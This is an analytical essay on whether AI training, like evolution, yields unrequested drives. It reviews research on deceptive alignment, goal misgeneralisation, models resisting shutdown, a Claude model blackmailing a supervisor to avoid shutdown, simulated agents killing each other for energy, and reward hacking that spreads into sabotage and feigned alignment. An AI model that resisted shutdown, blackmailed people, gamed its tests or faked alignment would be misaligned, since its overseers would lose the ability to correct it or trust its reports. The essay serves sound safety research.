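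Later training can be nearly as coarse as evolution. When developers give an agent a long task and score only the result, common methods strengthen every action in a successful attempt. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to repair a program, and one of them alters the test that checks the repair. If the attempt succeeds, training strengthens that step along with the other 199.

Evolution cannot correct a faulty reward system partway through an animal's life. Developers can examine a partly trained network, change its training data and penalise what they dislike. Pope considers this one of the most important differences. However, developers can only correct the faults they notice. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible failure called deceptive alignment, in which a network whose goal differs from the intended one understands that it is in training and scores well to avoid modification.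 An animal cannot fool natural selection in this way, because selection depends on the offspring the animal leaves and not on any inference about its motives.

### Starting from human text

Pretraining on human text has no counterpart in evolution. Culture is the closest analogue, but children feel hunger, pain and a need for company before they understand language. A language model, by contrast, can have concepts of fairness, death and obedience before developers reward any particular behaviour.

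One explanation of why selection produced proxies applies less well to language models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not perceive DNA, so a human who cared directly about spreading genes would have needed an innate theory of genetics. A child with this goal would have to work out that stubbing its toe would slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later before it had a reason to avoid the injury, and avoiding pain is a much simpler goal. A language model's input, by contrast, can include a description of what its developers are trying to achieve, so the model need not discover this from scratch.

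But a system can have a concept without caring about it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can imitate friendliness without becoming friendly, just as people can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. This is a good objection to the idea that learning from kind people's writing must make a model kind. It does not show that the model will be unkind, or that later training cannot make it act on the concepts it has learned.

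### When mutation follows a gradient

Gradient training calculates which way to change each weight, while mutation changes genes at random. Despite this difference, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the two kinds of search can converge.

They considered a single network with a loss U, a number that is lower when the network does better. At each step, the computer adds a small random number to every weight. It always keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, the computer keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β determines how strict the process is. For very small mutations with variance σ², each weight x then changes on average at the rate

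dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) × ∂U/∂x

This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Each individual run also has random noise around this average.

An example with one weight shows why. Suppose β is 1, the loss rises by 2 for each unit of the weight, and a mutation is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1. The computer always keeps the subtraction. The addition raises the loss by 0.2, so the computer keeps it with probability 0.82. The average change is (−0.1 + 0.82 × 0.1)/2 = −0.009, close to the −0.01 in the formula. The match depends on mutations being small. With mutations of 1, the average change would be −0.43, while the formula would give −1.

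If the computer rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average change still points down the slope, but its size no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version on a network with 8 hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, trained to reproduce a sine wave. Averaging the networks from 100 mutation runs gave nearly the same network as gradient descent.

Because random search does not calculate the gradient, most of the movement in a typical mutation is in directions that do not help. In a network of that size, a typical mutation has a total length of about 87σ, but the average progress down the slope is only about 0.4σ per attempt.

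Researchers have trained large language models with evolution strategies, a method related to evolution. They make many slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and move the original towards the alterations that scored well. If adding 0.1 to a weight gives a score of 5 and subtracting 0.1 gives 3, the estimated slope is (5 − 3)/0.2 = 10, so the weight should go up. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used this method to train models with billions of weights, with only 30 altered copies at each step. On an arithmetic puzzle, their models did better than ones trained with standard reinforcement learning. Their models also showed less tendency to exploit flaws in the reward, so the search method may affect what a model learns even when models are scored the same way.

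These results support the third step of the argument from evolution in one respect, because calculating slopes does not by itself make a process different in kind. But they do not answer Pope's objection, because Whitelam and colleagues mutated the weights of the network that acts, whereas biological mutations alter the genes that build a brain, which then does its own learning. The proof also assumes a fixed loss and one network at a time, but an animal's fitness depends on what other animals do. Whitelam and colleagues say the correspondence does not extend to methods in which networks in a population interact or change their structure.

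### Whether language models lack drives

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the differences between evolution and training leave language models with no drives of their own. Living things must keep taking in resources and rebuilding themselves, and those that failed left no descendants. Selection therefore gave animals built-in values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes.

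A language model does not maintain itself. Staff supply its data centre with power, and the model would stop if the power failed. Developers and users select models for usefulness, so Heylighen thinks the models have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". He expects them to be submissive and too eager to please, with no wish to dominate.

He is right that language models have not undergone the kind of selection that produced hunger or the fear of suffocation. His conclusion about their behaviour is weaker, because a system can acquire a drive without having a body that can die. A model that has acquired a preference for completing tasks might also protect itself in order to complete them, which is the instrumental convergence described earlier.

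If models absorb human values from text, as Heylighen says, they might also absorb the fear of death and the desire for power or revenge, because people write about those too. Heylighen concludes that a model designing a paperclip factory would have zero probability of suggesting people as raw material. He expects models to follow the values that most writers endorse, and he thinks training on human feedback strengthens this tendency. That may well describe their usual answers, but it does not justify a probability of zero.

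Heylighen also argues that no system could pursue power as a general means to its goals, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible courses. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible wordings. An intelligent system must therefore rely on a learned sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks this sense brings human values with it.

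Chess is a poor example for his case. Chess programs cannot examine every game either, yet they beat the best human players with winning as their only goal. Learning which moves are promising does not make them care about the opponent. Similarly, an agent could notice that someone was about to switch it off without having a list of every possible obstacle.

### Selection among AI systems

Evolution may be a better guide to whole populations of AI systems than to the training of one network. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems already meet the basic conditions for natural selection, because they vary, pass on traits to later versions, and leave different numbers of copies. He expected competition to favour selfish systems.

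The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that a population can meet these conditions without evolving the way wild animals do. A forum post with the same title gives the marginal example of computer viruses, the most infectious of which survive but often do not mutate. Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems to domestication, because people can choose docile AI systems just as they chose docile dogs for breeding. They agree with Hendrycks that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be dangerous.

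Selecting for docility only works if people can recognise it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated populations of models, each with a set of beliefs. Each belief had two scores, one for how well it did on an alignment test and one for how much good it actually did. Models with higher alignment test scores were more likely to produce the next generation. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it helped on the test but did harm.

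In one experiment, benign and deceptive beliefs did equally well on the test, while neutral ones did worse. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Their share might grow this way because the test removes neutral beliefs. For example, if a hypothetical population starts with 10% deceptive, 30% benign and 60% neutral beliefs, and the test eliminates all the neutral ones, the deceptive share rises to 25% even though deceptive beliefs have no advantage over benign ones.

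Part of the increase that Eicher reports comes from the counting method, because the final figure can include harmful beliefs from the neutral group. In a simpler version of the simulation, a test that perfectly tracked real value eliminated deceptive beliefs. In the most complex version, deception fell significantly only when the tests adapted, the evaluators improved and new beliefs could appear by mutation.

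In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people even though helping uses resources. In their mathematical model, a lineage consists of many AI copies that inherit the same policy. The copies may share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all. People can then restore some of them. If people prefer to restore copies that have been helpful, a lineage benefits from having some helpful members, much as a household benefits from insurance.

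When people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of copies that selection favours being helpful is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is the probability of a shared failure in each training and deployment cycle, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it. If p is 0.02 and c is 0.05, the formula gives these results:

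| Helpful copies that people restore (s) | Unhelpful copies that people restore | Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 28% |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 7% |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |

Dependence on people makes AI systems helpful only if people are also good at identifying the helpful ones and the systems don't become too good at restoring themselves. Judging AI systems takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave the work to others. Even when selection favours some help, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining.

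The result depends on copies acting independently. If all the copies in a lineage did the same thing at once, a mixed policy would no longer act as insurance, and selection would generally favour lineages that always helped or never did. This could matter a great deal for copies that share weights. The model also doesn't explain why a lineage helps, which could be out of habit, calculation or an acquired drive.

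Lo and Zhao also consider restrictions on systems that people judge to be unhelpful. Moderate penalties can make helping the better policy, but if people misjudge systems, very strong penalties can favour those that only appear helpful or that evade control. Once the restrictions end, the share of helpful systems falls again unless people keep giving more support to the systems that help them.

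## What trained AI agents show about unrequested drives

Researchers can check directly whether gradient training gives a network a goal that nobody chose. As with the red doors, they move a trained agent to a setting where goals that led to the same behavior during training lead to different behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with several simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

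In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin on the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but serve the wrong goal.

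Success rates can hide the failure, since an agent running past a coin often hits it by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.5%. Skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference.

The problem is easy to fix if the designer knows about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, most of the misgeneralisation disappeared. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level went on to find coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variation. Those trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there unless the cheese had also appeared across quite a large area in training.

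### Keys that open nothing

The agent's behavior in another of these games looks more like a drive. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and it earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

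These agents had never seen human text, so they were not imitating anyone. Training had taught them to pursue keys because keys were useful, and they kept collecting them when extra keys did not help with the task. They did so along new routes in mazes they had never seen. However, there is no evidence that this pursuit depends on what keys are worth. The agents' weights no longer changed during the test, so they could not learn that the extra keys were useless, and an overtrained habit of approaching keys would produce the same behavior.

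Such an agent may also have more than one goal. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the value of each situation and guided the actor's training. The critic gave the highest value to standing beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest.

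### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Language models are harder to interpret because they start from human writing and can reason about their situation. If one resists being switched off, there are at least four possible sources:

| Source | What it would mean | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The model behaves as characters in its training text do | The behaviour appears before reinforcement learning and varies with the story or the character's name |
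| Reinforcement | Training rewarded this behaviour or something like it | The behaviour appears after reinforcement learning, mostly in similar situations |
| Instrumental reasoning | Staying on helps with the current task | The behaviour stops when the task no longer requires it |
| A drive | The model pursues the outcome for its own sake | The behaviour continues without the task, by new means, and weakens once the outcome is secure or loses its value |

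These explanations can combine, because imitation and reinforcement explain how a behaviour arose, while instrumental reasoning and drives explain how it works now. For example, a model could acquire a drive by imitating novels, or learn to reason instrumentally because that earned rewards.

### Switching off a model in the middle of its work

In the best-known shutdown experiments, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would shut the model down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction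 took priority over everything else.

Nobody had asked the models to protect themselves, but somebody had asked them to finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether this conflict explained the resistance, using a similar set-up with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted any response other than immediately going ahead with the shutdown as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or look around first. Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts:

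| What the researchers changed | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing: shutdown interrupts the task without advance warning | 7% |
| They warned the model about shutdown and told it to comply | 84% |
| They said that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply | 100% |
| They added that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| They kept the original instructions but shut the model down after the task | 100% |

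The last row is the most informative because the model has no task-related reason to stay on and gets no added instruction about priorities. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in this condition, over 500 attempts each. This suggests that the models resisted shutdown to finish the task rather than from a drive to survive, and Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance mainly to a push to complete tasks.

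A weak preference for survival could still exist, hidden by a stronger tendency to follow instructions. The experiment is also a poor test of self-preservation if the model doubts that the threat is real. Among the attempts in which Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of cases, rising to 89% when the researchers had warned it in advance.

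Perfect scores also don't rule out rare failures. If a model resists with probability p, the chance of seeing no resistance in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is above 5% for any p below about 0.3% with 1,000 attempts, and for any p up to just under 3% with 100 attempts. In a small replication published by the course provider BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

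"Ambiguity" may not be the best name for the cause. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models had inferred that shutdown would stop them from finishing, and had merely given more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter said this was exactly the reasoning that the theory of instrumental goals predicts. One of the researchers replied that it was a narrow inference about one task, not evidence of a general tendency to seek survival. The commenter thought the distinction made little difference, because a more capable model would draw the same inference in more and more tasks.

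The commenter is right that clearer instructions don't remove the reasoning, but the experiments don't show that the reasoning spreads. Thorstad adds that the models were solving maths problems rather than doing anything harmful, so we can learn little from the results about whether an AI system would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. He also objects that most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, which is true of resistance to clear instructions, but the three strongest models all resisted without such instructions.

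It is still unclear why the models persisted so strongly in finishing tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks is an obvious possible cause, and this persistence could itself be an acquired drive, but the experiments did not compare the same model before and after such training. They also used models from 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced.

### Blackmail and the character's name

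In another test, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The written reasoning in such cases is often instrumental. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the model writes that it has to stay on to serve its assigned goal.

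But an agent that reasoned only from its goal would have the same reasons to act whatever it was called. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a related scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and found that it behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. They think the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and, where safety training doesn't apply, defaults to acting like AI characters in fiction.

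The name alone can't establish this, because it might activate safety training without showing where the underlying behaviour came from. Changing the training stories gives better evidence. When the researchers trained a model on fiction about well-behaved AI systems, with no particular focus on blackmail, it misbehaved less in these tests.

The researchers also tracked several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Misconduct fell, even in a version without the special documents, so they concluded that reinforcement was not the source. However, the training environments were designed to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't rule out that rewards for coding or other tasks encourage misconduct.

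Models sometimes protect other models too. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers who studied this "peer preservation" suggest it may reflect human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers. If so, a model might resist a shutdown without caring about its own survival, because it is reproducing a more general human reluctance to let someone come to harm.

### Survival in a simulated world

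Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents in a world similar to those of the evolved foragers. The agents lived on a 30 by 30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and each food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill others for their energy. The researchers gave the agents these rules but did not tell them to survive.

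In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" lowered GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

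Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival strategies from human text. This seems the best explanation for the agents' foraging and fighting, since they had no other task that required them to stay alive. The prompt also told each agent its age in "steps survived", listed its descendants and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". A plausible continuation of that prompt will describe a creature trying to live. The extra sentence telling the model that it was only playing a game doesn't settle whether it has a real drive, because a model with one might also relax on learning this.

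In the second experiment, agents had to fetch treasure from the north, and in one version a belt of poison lay in the way. With the poison there, four models complied in only 33% of trials, although three of them had always complied when the route was safe. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. But turning back could have been a sensible response to an impossible task. The instructions said that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", and a dead agent can't collect treasure. Even the models that always went ahead made only about half as much progress north as they did on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way.

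A better version of the test would let the agent reach the treasure and then die, so that dying would not stop it from finishing the task. Repeating the test with a model from before reinforcement learning would show whether later training had contributed.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this during reinforcement learning on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other situations. The models cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, though training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors.

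The team also found that if the instructions during training said exploiting the flaws was acceptable, the models still exploited them but the misconduct did not spread. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The model was trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, then assessed for misconduct with an automated auditor and two staged temptations. Models that learned to cheat became clearly worse on these measures, but those that never learned to cheat did not. Inoculated models also cheated, but scored much like models that had never cheated.

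If training on cheating had strengthened bad behaviour in general, permission to cheat should have made no difference. More likely, the model had learned from text that people who cheat against the rules also tend to lie and scheme, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthened those tendencies too. Pretraining would then shape how far a new lesson spreads, much as an inherited bias determined what Garcia and Koelling's rats associated with illness.

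Jose and Stastny also tried to change this association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to praise reward hacking and defended it when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so chance alone would put the four highest scores in this group once in 126 times.

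Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did influence models, which adopted those stances after learning to cheat. Adding an association may therefore be easier than replacing one. The result is also a reason not to treat a model's answer about its values as a guide to how later training will affect it.

Other replications found that misconduct spread less. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most learned to cheat, but their overall misconduct rates in the most affected runs were only about 4% to 15%. One test, in which the model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing, accounted for much of the increase. A small model framed the colleague 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another with the same settings.

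Golechha and colleagues used a control model that went through the same training with the exploits disabled. The small model's control also drifted towards misconduct, so cheating did not cause the whole change. Two of the four models had already become worse after exposure to documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation had no measurable benefit in these experiments.

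### A drive for reward or a set of tricks

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B without the documents, on a wider range of flawed coding tasks. The models discovered the exploits for themselves, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. Both also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. But their misconduct stayed near zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study.

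In the one exception, the trained Kimi sometimes failed a test in which it could interfere with a monitoring system. The original model sometimes failed the same test, so the cheating may not have caused the trained model's failures.

Even when Yudelson and Ivanov told their models during training that reward hacking was unacceptable, the models did not develop wider misconduct. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so they were not immune. The result might differ from Anthropic's because of the missing documents, the models, the variety of exploits or the amount of training.

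Their results also bear on whether a model can acquire a drive for reward itself. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a tendency for models to reorganise their behaviour around whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards. If this tendency had become a drive, the models they studied should have looked for ways to score highly wherever there was a score. Instead, they did well in situations resembling their training and often gave up elsewhere. In a maze task, they could have found an easier way to score by exploring, but they usually didn't look for one. They did take it on the few occasions they came across it.

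Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had mostly learned tricks, with a mild tendency to prefer them to honest work. This finding fits the reinforcement row of the table better than it fits a drive. Longer or more varied training might give a different result.

Models in everyday use may have picked up a related tendency. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports convince reviewers of successes that did not happen. It tentatively attributes some failures in reviewing to a general, learned tendency to play down problems. Training could easily reward this, because a grader who misses a problem gives a higher score. But these observations are of finished models, and they can't show when the tendency arose without an earlier version for comparison.

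### How far a trained character carries over

Developers also try to instil motives deliberately, which shows how far a lesson can reach beyond the situations used to teach it. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it gave in when tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

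| Additional training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with better reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final revision | about 3 million | 19% |

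The advice resembled the tests much less than the other examples did, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar temptations, and it improved the model's results on a broader assessment of its behaviour more than the other data did. Good reasoning seems to matter more than correct behaviour, because the advice had little effect unless Claude first rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

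In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical later training, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on first.

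OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. The effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to vanish after the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and training on documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic used different documents and the reinforcement learning in its test of persistence was aimed at harmlessness. Together, the two sets of results suggest that documents alone are an unreliable way to give a model lasting values.

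Anthropic's assessment has become more cautious. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and its pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the misconduct could be.

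Even after successful training, a model may know about a character without having fully adopted it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a model's written reasoning may not resolve such cases for much longer, because Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.
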